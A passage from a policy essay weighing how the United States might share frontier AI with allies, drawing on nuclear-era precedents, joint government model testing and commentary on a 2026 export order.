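An exemption could repeat the 1958 incentive, depending on how countries qualified. If Washington exempted only countries with strong AI industries, other allies would have a reason to build their own. If it required good security, checks on customers and a ban on passing the technology to others, they would have a reason to meet those requirements instead. Similarly, under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

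Any such club risks annoying the allies outside it. An exemption that depends on one administration also gives allies little security, because the next administration can cancel it. Britain has relied on the 1958 agreement for decades partly because it is a treaty and Congress had changed the law to permit it.

### Shared safety testing

The United States could share what it knows about AI risks even if it withheld a model's capabilities, much as it advised the British on the Windscale graphite in 1948 while withholding weapons data.

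American and British government institutes already test AI models together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how they examined a new Chinese model in July, before its developer published the weights. They found it significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the most recent frontier models. Neither government had to reveal an American company's secrets to do this.

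Testing an unreleased American model requires more trust, because the testers learn what it can do and how to get round its safeguards. Jeffrey Ding found the same difficulty in a study of nuclear safety, where sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and could expose sensitive information (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

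Shared testing is the least likely of the four policies to repeat the "substantial progress" incentive. Developers have valued the work of Britain's institute even though Britain has no frontier model. An ally that wanted to take part would have a reason to train good testers, who would also be useful to the United States. Testing would not give the ally's hospitals or companies access to the model, so it could only supplement an exemption.

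American companies might accept stricter testing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party two days before the June order. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An allied institute could be one of the testers.

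### What writers on the nuclear analogy conclude

Ord recommends treating the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. His main lesson for AI is that research on controlling it has to proceed alongside research on making it more powerful. Some people have proposed putting off the work on control until just before AI reaches general intelligence, but Ord argues that rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it.

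Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She concludes that the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ greatly, because it supplies concepts and warnings about policies that will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also finds disagreement about secrecy. In one of the works, Katja Grace judges that the physicist Leo Szilard's early campaign to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, on early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is specifically about how a leading country should treat its allies.

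Other writers are more critical of secrecy. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy. In the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they expect secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful role in governing powerful technologies. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that secrecy about general atomic research failed to prevent the arms race, while the use of the bomb on Japan accelerated it. This is consistent with Stalin giving the Soviet bomb project top priority only after Hiroshima. But the argument concerns general research, and the United States did keep its hydrogen bomb design from Moscow for some time.

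The Economist's *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026), an editorial published six days after the June order, took the order as proof of American strength. It argued that the order had instantly shown everyone that the American government could decide who used the world's most important technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written after the order ended, described American policy as volatile and damaging to international work on AI safety.

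The Economist was right about the immediate power. But Washington lifted the ban within three weeks, and while it was in force foreigners could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese open-weight models.
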